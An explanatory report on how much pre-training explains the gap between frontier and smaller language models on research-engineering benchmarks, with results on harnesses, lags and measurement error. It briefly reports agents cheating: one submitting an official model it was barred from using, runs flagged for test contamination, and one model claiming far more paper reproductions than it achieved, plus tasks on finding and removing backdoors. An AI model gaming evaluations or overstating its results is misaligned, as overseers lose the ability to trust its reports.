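# How Far Pre-training Explains the Gap Between Frontier and Smaller Language Models on Research Engineering

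## The question, and how a language model is made

Large language models can now do much of the technical work of machine-learning research. They write training code, run experiments, reproduce papers and speed up programs against a measured target. In a research-engineering task, an agent (a language model with software that lets it act on a computer) writes and runs this kind of code and is scored on the result. Frontier models, the most capable models of the day, are mostly proprietary, and they outscore the smaller models that anyone can download. A natural explanation is pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Frontier developers can afford more of it, with bigger models and more carefully chosen data, but they can also afford more of everything else, so it is not obvious how much of the gap pre-training explains.

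*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a typical task of this kind. An agent gets ten hours, an internet connection, one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and a small model that can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions. It must make the model as good as possible at one benchmark, such as school arithmetic, Python problems or health advice. The agent is given no code or data, and it may not train on the test questions or submit a model that somebody else has trained.

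In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to solve the Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It checked the clock, the processor and Gemma's starting score, which was zero on 20 problems. It then searched for a public set of coding examples and wrote a training script with a filter to exclude HumanEval problems. The first attempt, on 203,178 examples, timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. The new model failed to load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent identified and fetched the file, then measured a score of 28.7%. A last round of training raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees.

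Weaker agents often fail to get that far. Many runs of Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, in the same software, ended after half an hour to three hours without a working model to submit. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once gave up after repeated failures and submitted the official chat version of the model it had to train.

The successful run used no new ideas about training. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 runs on this benchmark and found that agents almost never change their plan. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs differed in training method, data source or sequence of stages. The researchers conclude that frontier agents execute reliably and rarely rethink their plans. "Reliably" is too strong, since by their count only 900 of the 1,338 runs started training a model. An agent earns a high score on this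 benchmark mostly by getting a standard recipe to work in time.

### From predicting text to running experiments

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Pre-training feeds it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. Rank and colleagues note that base models often fail tests because they put the answer in the wrong format, even though they already have the knowledge. They also say pre-training should help with research engineering in particular, because agents find the basic recipe for fine-tuning easy when examples of it are common on the internet and therefore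 in the pre-training data.

Mid-training comes next. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as more next-token prediction on a curated mix of data, with extra mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, normally with less data than the phase before it and more than the phase after. The proportions vary widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the small model SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pre-training and 3.2 trillion of mid-training, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had 5.93 trillion and 150 billion.

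Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers or example agent runs. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at a task, a checker scores them (for example, by running a program's tests), and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers add preference tuning between the two, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, can be used at any of these stages. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot AI used agent runs by its earlier models for the SFT of Kimi K3, trained nine specialist versions with RL, and then distilled all nine into one model.

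Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of training for a 32-billion-parameter model, which gives an idea of the stages' relative lengths. On a cluster of up to 1,024 H100s, base training took about 47 days, including a day and a half of mid-training. Post-training took about 9 days, partly because the team ran each of its stages several times to find good settings. The mid-training data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. The released base model has already been through mid-training, so a comparison of two "base models" is likely to reflect more than their pre-training.

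How far RL can improve a model depends on what the model can already do occasionally, because RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. A base model's post-training headroom is the amount it can still gain from post-training. Researchers often gauge it with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If one model solves every problem with probability 0.2, and another always solves the same fifth of the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 20%. With eight independent attempts, the first reaches 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, while the second stays at 20%. The first has much more headroom because RL can reinforce its occasional successes on every problem.

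Finally, the harness, also known as a scaffold, is the software around the finished model. It shows the model the state of the work, runs any command the model writes, adds the output to the record, and repeats. When the record grows too long for the model to process, the harness compresses it. The model's parameters do not change during this process.

### Counting size and compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For pre-training the usual estimate is

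C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, for which N could mean either total or active parameters. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters but uses about 13 billion per token. The hardware must hold all 47 billion in memory, but the compute depends on the 13 billion active ones. A model name such as "35B-A3B" means 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones.

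*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Pre-training therefore took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴, operations. (Using total parameters in the formula would make the answer about 31 times too high.) The larger Olmo 3 model uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token and had about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pre-training phase, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. So Kimi K2 has about thirty times as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 but took less than three times as much compute to pre-train.

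Compute also doesn't capture everything about pre-training. Neurohive reports that Kimi K3's design reaches the same prediction error as Kimi K2's with about 2.5 times less compute, thanks to a new architecture and retuned training settings. "Pre-training quality and scale" is best read as covering compute, model size, and the amount and selection of data. These can vary separately, and they sometimes trade off against each other, since on a fixed compute budget a model with more active parameters has to be trained on fewer tokens.

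### Proprietary against open, large against small

The gap between proprietary and open models is different from the gap between large and small models, although people sometimes treat the two as the same. Kimi K3, from July 2026, is both open-weight and very large. Moonshot AI has released its weights, and its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models it tested, including proprietary ones.

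Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Neurohive points out that Moonshot did not release its training datasets, whereas the Olmo team released its data and intermediate versions of the model along with the final weights. This difference matters a lot to anyone trying to trace a skill back to pre-training.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, measures the gap between proprietary and open models as a lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In February 2026 Lambert estimated the lag at about six months and saw no sign of it shrinking. We can learn little about small models from this lag, because the open models closest to the frontier are mostly very large. A 4-billion-parameter open model differs from Claude Opus in both size and openness.

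### Rival explanations

Besides pre-training, there are several other candidates for what produces the gap, or distorts it:

- Post-training. A frontier developer may run more RL, on more tasks that resemble research engineering. Two agents built on the same base model could then score very differently.
- Distillation. This one mostly narrows the gap. Lambert thinks that a large part of the open models' catching up comes from constant distillation of the best closed models, though it may matter less as RL takes over. To the extent that this is right, the gap in scores understates the gap in pre-training.
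- Harness and running budget. Rank and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, barely above the 7.5% of base models with no training at all. Hours, tokens and the number of attempts can matter too.
- Benchmark leakage. Test questions find their way into training data, and developers can tune a model to well-known tests. On PostTrainBench the agents can also cheat during the run. Rank and colleagues counted 23 contamination flags, 12 of them against Claude Opus 4.6, their top scorer. A flagged run gets the untrained model's score, but the judge is itself a language model and can miss things.

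A leaderboard cannot separate these causes, because frontier and small models differ in all of them at once. Sometimes the test conditions differ too. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists PostTrainBench scores of 36.6 for Kimi K3 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, so the two-point gap is not reliable evidence about pre-training. Both models ran on H20 processors, whereas three other scores in the same row come from the official H100 runs.

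Outside researchers can control how models are tested but not how they were made. Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 the same harness, prompt, hardware and small model to train. The two averaged 33.3 and 32.5 over three benchmarks, although Opus led by 15 points in arithmetic and GLM by 12 in coding, on three runs each. The two agents still differ in pre-training, post-training and perhaps distillation, and outsiders cannot correct for these differences because proprietary developers rarely publish a model's size or data. Open-weight developers don't release everything either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, the closest rival to their own model, has no released base version.

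A decisive comparison would start from two base models that differ in only one aspect of pre-training, such as the number of tokens. Both would go through the same mid-training, SFT and RL, then attempt tasks that had not been published before training ended, with the same harness, time, hardware and token allowance. Even then, the shared post-training recipe could favour one model if it had been developed on that model. To avoid a similar bias when comparing two schedules for the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment), Moonshot searched for settings separately for each, because shared settings would favour whichever schedule they suited better.

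The experiment would also need a second post-training recipe, because the effects of pre-training and post-training may not be additive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak base model with weak post-training scores 10. Better pre-training alone raises the score to 15, better post-training alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 40. Pre-training then accounts for 5 of the 30 points if it is improved first and 20 if it is improved last. Both figures are correct, so in this case pre-training has no single share of the gap. Testing for this requires training at least two base models and post-training each one twice, once with each recipe. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one pass through all the stages costs about $2.75 million for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is well below frontier scale.

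## How large the gap is on research-engineering tasks

By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models, which are very large, come within a few points of leading proprietary models on one well-known research-engineering benchmark. Smaller models remain far behind, scoring below 10 out of 100 on the newest test. Hardly anyone has tested a frontier model and a small one on the same tasks in the same harness, so most published gaps reflect other differences as well as model size.

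### Training a small model

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to train a small model for one benchmark. It has 28 tasks, which pair each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues reported average scores of 23.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, 21.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The small models score 7.5 before the agent trains them, and three open-weight agents hardly improved on that. MiniMax M2.1 reached 9.3, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 reached 7.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 7.2. For GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, five of the seven benchmark averages exactly match those of the untrained models, so most of those runs probably ended without a usable new model.

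These agents are not small (Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters), so the March results provide little evidence about the effect of size. Two proprietary models, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max (7.4) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.9), scored below the open-weight GLM-5 (13.9) and Kimi K2.5 (10.3).

The test conditions also favoured the proprietary models. Most proprietary agents ran three times per task in their developers' own harnesses, while the open models ran once, in the open-source OpenCode. Among the models run in OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro still leads GLM-5 by almost eight points, but Gemini 3 Pro (14.9) leads GLM-5 by only one point.

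Part of the agents' gain is formatting. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1 instead of 7.5. Only five of the 22 agent configurations scored above 18.1.

By November the open models had nearly caught up. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a new harness for this benchmark, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2, Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9, Kimi K3 at 32.0 and GLM-5.2 at 31.7. It takes the scores of these general-purpose agents from the public PostTrainBench results and does not rerun them. All four had the same tasks, time limit and scoring formula, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the other three ran in Claude Code. The fairest comparison is therefore between Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, which are 0.9 points apart. Repeated runs of one agent in March typically had a standard deviation of about two points, so the two are effectively tied.

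The 4.3 points between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol come entirely from one benchmark. PostTrainBench weights each benchmark by the inverse of the distance between the untrained small models and their developers' own finished versions, so benchmarks with little room for improvement count for more. With those weights, the difference breaks down as follows:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Effect on Kimi K3's total |
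|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23% | 7.5 | 11.7 | +0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 22% | 30.1 | 25.2 | −1.1 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 18% | 27.4 | 31.8 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 11% | 64.0 | 62.3 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9% | 69.5 | 76.3 | +0.6 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 9% | 26.4 | 36.7 | +0.9 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7% | 94.4 | 9.7 | −6.3 |

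GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Kimi K3 depends on function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. If Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol there, its total would have been about 38.3, two points ahead. Scores on the function-calling benchmark seem to be close to all-or-nothing. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored exactly 1.5, the same as the untrained model, and in March GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 with a standard deviation of 50.8. The lead is therefore weak evidence about pre-training. Moonshot AI's own figures also reverse the order, with Kimi K3 two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

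The November list leaves out Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-6 models, so the real frontier at that date was probably higher. It also includes no small open model, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The list supports the claim that the biggest open models are close to the proprietary models of mid-2026 at this task, but it does not show whether a 30-billion-parameter model could do it.

### Editing weights directly

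Smaller models do appear in a more unusual test, weight-space programming, in which an agent changes a network's behaviour without using gradients. Engineers normally change a network's behaviour by training it in many small steps, using gradients to find the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error. The agent instead inspects the parameters as arrays of numbers, runs the network on a limited number of inputs, and overwrites some of the numbers. In one successful run, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 0.00026% of the weights of a 360-million-parameter model and raised its accuracy at writing database queries from 34% to 97%.

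*How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) presents 152 tasks of this kind on networks of 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the read tasks, the agent works out how a network was made or altered, for example which of two near-identical copies has a hidden backdoor. In the edit tasks, it makes a specified change, such as removing the backdoor, and in the skill tasks, it makes the network better at something, from calculus to writing COBOL. The researchers shuffle the network's internal units without changing its behaviour, so an agent can't identify it by comparing it with a public copy. Seven easy tasks aren't scored, and some of the others have two versions, which gives 168 scored items.

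Read tasks need a correction for guessing. If q is the quality of the agent's answer between 0 and 1, and b is the average quality of answers that models give without seeing the weights, the score is

s = 100 × max(0, (q − b) / (1 − b))

An agent that gets 0.7 on a task where blind guesses average 0.4 scores 50. On the other tasks, leaving the network unchanged scores 0 and a perfect edit scores 100. The overall index is the average of the 168 scores.

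| Model | Weights | Read | Edit | Skill | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 74.1 | 65.2 | 35.8 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.0 | 51.4 | 26.0 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 28.8 | 49.0 | 31.0 | 33.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Closed | 53.3 | 38.9 | 14.5 | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 13.0 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 17.1 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
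| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 16.5 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Open | 13.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 8.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Open | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

Moreira and Lumburovska tested no flagship open model. They ran each of the four open models on one to four H100s. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Kimi K3 even at one bit per parameter. The 43-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B is therefore a gap between the frontier and small to mid-sized open models. Kimi K3 might score anywhere between those two models.

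Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest proprietary models in the test, score about the same as the open models. If being proprietary or having a big company's post-training were enough for a high score, these two should have done better. This suggests that the gap is due to size, but the evidence is not very strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish parameter counts and may also give their small models less RL, or RL on different tasks.

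Haiku and Luna also fail differently from the open models. Excluding runs stopped by a safety filter, Haiku returned an unedited network in 67% of its edit and skill runs, and Luna did so in 34%. Both stopped after an average of 15 or 16 replies, compared with 44 to 77 for the four leaders. MiniMax-M2.7 kept going and edited the network in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits scored zero. Haiku may have some ability that the test missed, because its early stopping could come from post-training or from its command-line software. Anthropic's safety filter also stopped 28 of Haiku's runs, which count as zeros. Without those runs, Haiku's index would be 10.7, still far below GPT-6.1 Terra's.

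Trial and error explains much of the lead. On four skills, the researchers also ran a version in which the agent had to design its edit by reasoning, with at most ten passes through the network to check it. GPT-6.1 Sol's score roughly halved, from 73.4 to 37.2, while Terra dropped from 26.8 to 0.4 and Sonnet from 46.0 to 6.6. Qwen3.8-27B scored 10.0 under the same rule, ahead of both Sonnet and Terra. With four items and one run each, that could easily be luck, but it fits the rest of the data, in which the stronger models win mostly by proposing edits, testing them and keeping what works.

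### Older tests and paper reproduction

RE-Bench was for some time the standard test of research engineering. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agent gets a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six H100s, and a way to measure progress. The seven environments are:

- speeding up a training program
- writing a faster kernel (a small program that runs on the graphics processor)
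- repairing a model's damaged embeddings
- running a scaling-law experiment
- building a language model from a restricted set of operations
- fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions
- writing a harness that solves programming-contest problems in Rust

For *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts to compare with AI agents. When both had two hours in total, the best agents of the time, built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

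That comparison is out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a data page that draws on METR's later run logs and counts each run as a success or a failure, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 62%. Among open models, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 12%, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in about 5%, and Qwen2.5-72B in none. A 97% success rate leaves little room to measure further progress by the best models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the same problem at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

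Opus 4.6 scores 92 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on RE-Bench, but GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6, scores only 25%. The research group Epoch AI rates these two proprietary models within a point of each other on general capability. Whatever separates them on RE-Bench (the pass mark, the harness, or training on similar tasks) could also explain much of the gap between Opus 4.6 and the open models. Of the open models, gpt-oss-120b did better than the far larger Kimi K2 Thinking, but the percentages are consistent with about 40 runs per model, so the difference is perhaps five successes against two.

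The ranking is different for reproducing published papers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) asked agents to recover one specified result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. It tested four models in the same plain harness with the same budgets: the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and Meta's proprietary Muse Spark 1.2. DeepSeek did best overall, reproducing 14 of 34 papers with released code, data and weights, 9 of 33 where it had to train the model itself, and 4 of 33 where it had to write the code from the paper's description. Muse Spark did slightly better on this last group, with 15% against DeepSeek's 12%.

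DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 are indistinguishable at editing weights, scoring 4.4 and 4.5, but in RECLAIM DeepSeek reproduced 27 papers and MiniMax only 10. The weight-editing tasks are evidently so hard for this group that scores near zero hide real differences. MiniMax also claimed 43 successes, far more than the 10 it achieved, whereas DeepSeek claimed only 19. Unsuccessful runs used 29% of their processor time on average, so hardware limits don't explain the failures.

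Salunkhe and colleagues left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of RECLAIM because of cost, so it can't measure the gap to the frontier. It does show that a proprietary model needn't beat an open one when both use the same harness. All four models came out after the papers and may have trained on the released code, so there is some risk of memorisation. That risk is lower for the papers without code, where the two best models are one paper apart.

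Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested only 2025 frontier models in the main experiments of *ResearchGym*, so they don't report a size gap, but their results show how unreliable single runs can be. They removed the new method from five recent papers and had agents try to beat the older methods that remained. GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method. On one task, which requires a model to learn new classes without forgetting old ones, GPT-5's average accuracy was 31% with a standard deviation of 37 points, and its best run reached 80%. Two models with identical abilities could end up 50 points apart in single runs of a task like that. RECLAIM and the weight-editing benchmark both use one run per task, so their averages over 100 or more tasks are much more reliable than their results on a few tasks.

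### The gap in months

The gap sounds smaller when expressed as a lag. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and found that the best open-weight model was four months behind the leading model on average from January to late May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to the open model. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the leading model's, the lag is six months.

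*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and measures the lag from the first day a public proprietary model matched the leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

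A short lag is compatible with a large difference in scores. If G is the score gap and r is the speed at which the frontier improves, the lag is roughly

L ≈ G / r

so when the frontier moves fast, even a big gap amounts to a few months. PostTrainBench has a good example. Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 and scored 10.3. The first proprietary model in the March results to exceed that was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag 70 days. But GPT-5.2 was already on sale in January and scored 21.4. Measured from the untrained 7.5, Kimi K2.5 had achieved a fifth of GPT-5.2's improvement.

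Lags can also jump with small changes in score, because the frontier advances in steps. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. If these were the only proprietary models, an open model scoring 149.9 would match August's frontier by Raschka's rule, and one scoring 150.1 would match November's. A difference of 0.2 points, well within the index's margin of error, would change the lag by more than three months.

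Individual benchmarks mostly give longer lags. The usual method is to set score thresholds, for example every five percentage points, and measure the time between a proprietary model first crossing each one and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the typical lag in mid-2026 was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The average excludes thresholds that no open model has crossed yet, so it leaves out the worst gaps until an open model closes them.

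These lags, like Lambert's estimate, are for the best open model of any size, so they are closer to the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 than to the one between GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B.

### Errors in the measurements

The difference between public and private test results suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities. Developers of open models may filter test questions out of the training data less thoroughly, or tune harder to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI considers the tuning plausible. Either would make the measured gap too small. PostTrainBench is public, and Moonshot now lists it on a model card, which gives the company a reason to tune its models for it. The weight-editing tasks are so new that no developer is likely to have trained for them, so the large gap on those tasks is harder to dismiss.

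Leaks can also favor proprietary models. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the owners of the ARC-AGI puzzles have to send their semi-private questions to the companies' servers to test proprietary models. If this access raised the proprietary models' scores, the measured gap on those tests is too large.

Faulty hosting also exaggerates the gap. Anyone can serve an open model, and some hosting companies do it with bugs or shortcuts that subtly lower its performance. Private tests are especially likely to be affected, because their owners often choose outside hosts that promise to keep no data. Some of the extra lag on private tests may therefore come from bad hosting, and the published figures don't separate this from leakage. Moreira and Lumburovska, and Salunkhe and colleagues, avoided this problem by running the open models on their own hardware,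 although researchers can also make configuration mistakes.

Unreleased models make the gap look too small. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that proprietary developers may hold back their best models, and a lag measured from public release leaves out the months when the company already had the model. This matters more than usual for automated research, because developers are the most likely to use an unreleased model for research engineering.

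The choice of models to test can bias the measured gap in either direction. Evaluators tend to run more proprietary models than open ones, which favours the proprietary side because the best of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. But when evaluators can't afford the most expensive models, as in RECLAIM, they leave out the frontier, which can make the gap look smaller.

WeirdML is a useful check on several of these errors. Each model writes code to train a small machine-learning model on unusual data, and the best of its five attempts per run counts. The data is private, and one person runs every model through the same software. By mid-2025, when the benchmark had 19 tasks, the best open models (Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) had roughly caught up with DeepSeek-R1, but none had matched o1-preview, which was then 11 months old. On other benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 had reached some of o1-preview's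 scores within 4.3 months. The lag on WeirdML, which covers a small part of research engineering, was more than twice as long as those results suggested.

That was before Kimi K3, and scores on WeirdML are also nearing the maximum. According to The Aggregate Digest (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.9% in July 2026. With only about 11 points left to gain, even a much better proprietary model could score only slightly higher, so open models may soon appear to close the gap whether or not they really have.

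## How much depends on the agent software and the running budget

Changing the harness has changed the same model's score on research-engineering tasks by anywhere from 0 to 28 points. Weaker models often gain more than stronger ones, so part of the published gap between frontier and small models comes from the software around them. Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed usually affects the score more than changing the harness does.

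### What the harness does

During a research task, a harness repeats four steps:

1. It gives the model the task, the files and the time limit, and either asks for a plan or leaves planning to the model.
2. It runs the model's code and returns the output, such as an error message or a score.
3. It stores the attempt and its result.
4. It picks an earlier attempt to revise, or lets the model pick one.

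In Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the model directs this loop, deciding what to try and when to stop. The harness provides tools for editing files, running commands, searching and managing a long record. Other harnesses follow a fixed search procedure and call the model only to carry out each step.

AIDE is a fixed search procedure for machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. It stores complete solutions in a tree, adds branches by having the model revise earlier solutions, and stops when time runs out or the tree is full.

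*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed procedure. The agent searches the web for four types of model that suit the task, has the language model write a script for each, and merges the best scripts. It then disables or changes parts of the code in turn to find which matters most, tries several rewrites of that part alone, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. After four rounds, it combines two finished solutions. It also runs separate checks for bugs, unused data files, and test data that has leaked into training.

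### The same model in different harnesses

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 75 past Kaggle competitions in three open-source agent harnesses. They counted how often it would have won a medal, which requires finishing in the top 10% to 40%, depending on the number of teams. It earned medal-level scores in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. In each harness, between 44% and 55% of attempts produced a valid submission, so AIDE did better mostly because its solutions were better. OpenHands and MLAB let the model decide how to proceed, and their runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements for up to 24 hours.

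On the 22 easiest of these competitions, Gemini 2.0 Flash won medals in 25.8% of attempts with AIDE and 43.9% with MLE-STAR. Part of the gain probably came from MLE-STAR's web search. For image classification, the AIDE runs mostly used ResNet, a design from 2015, while the MLE-STAR runs mostly used newer ones. Nam and colleagues suspect that language models tend to choose methods common in their pre-training data, and a search engine can partly correct for that.

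Those models are long out of date, but the harness still mattered on PostTrainBench in 2026. Besides the 12-point drop for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in OpenCode, Rank and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about three points lower outside Google's harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored no lower outside Anthropic's.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) left the model in charge but gave it written procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the model has to use a particular training library, do a small trial run first, and inspect 15 sample answers after each evaluation. In OpenCode, these procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.7 to 23.4 and that of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6. This halved the gap between the two models from 7.6 points to 3.8, and DeepSeek with the procedures scored about the same as GPT-5.4 without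 them.

These gains are uncertain. In Codex, AutoTrainess raised GPT-5.4 from 23.2 to 26.9, but Rank and colleagues had measured GPT-5.4 in plain Codex at 20.2. The two scores for plain Codex differ by almost as much as the gain. Yu and colleagues also removed the procedures one group at a time, using one of the four small models. With only the training procedures removed, GPT-5.4 scored 20.2, well below the 26.7 it got with no procedures at all. Either the procedures depend heavily on one another or the scores are very noisy.

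*TrainExplorer* divides the work among several agents that all use the same model. A planning agent picks strategies from a library of over 300 papers. A second agent proposes a change to an earlier attempt, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth compares the new result with the old one. The agents change one component at a time to identify which changes help. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 this way, compared with 31.7 in ordinary Claude Code and 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. GLM-5.2 also switched training method or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code, so the harness can partly fix the rigid planning that Lim and colleagues found.

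About 3.3 of the 7.3 points that TrainExplorer gains over Claude Code come from function calling, the benchmark with nearly all-or-nothing scores. TrainExplorer picks its final model using the same evaluator that grades it, so trying more candidates gives it more chances of a lucky score. GPT-5.6 Sol might well regain the lead if run in TrainExplorer, but nobody has published a score for that combination.

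*ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on PostTrainBench. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 in OpenCode, 21.6 in the paper's own simple harness, and 33.4 with a tool that generates training data. The first improvement came mostly from getting runs to finish, since most of GLM-4.7's runs in OpenCode had left the small model unimproved. The score of 21.6 is only 3.5 points above what the untrained models get with a few worked examples in the prompt. The second improvement may come partly from distillation rather than the harness, because language models inside ANDES write the training questions and answers, and some of them may be stronger than GLM-4.7.

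The best harness also depends on the model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about training small models for this work, but it also tests the standard versions in several harnesses. On the 22 easy Kaggle competitions, Qwen3-14B won six medals in AIDE, four in a simple model-directed loop and two in AIRA, another search procedure. Qwen3-30B-A3B did best in AIRA, with four medals against three in each of the other two.

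Differences of a few medals could be luck. The results are clearer on MLE-Dojo, which scores agents by their rank against human competitors on 62 other Kaggle tasks. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 9.6 in MLE-Dojo's own harness, MLE-Agent, to 37.7 in AIDE, and its share of valid submissions rose from 27% to 74%. But Qwen3-30B-A3B scored slightly higher in MLE-Agent than in AIDE.

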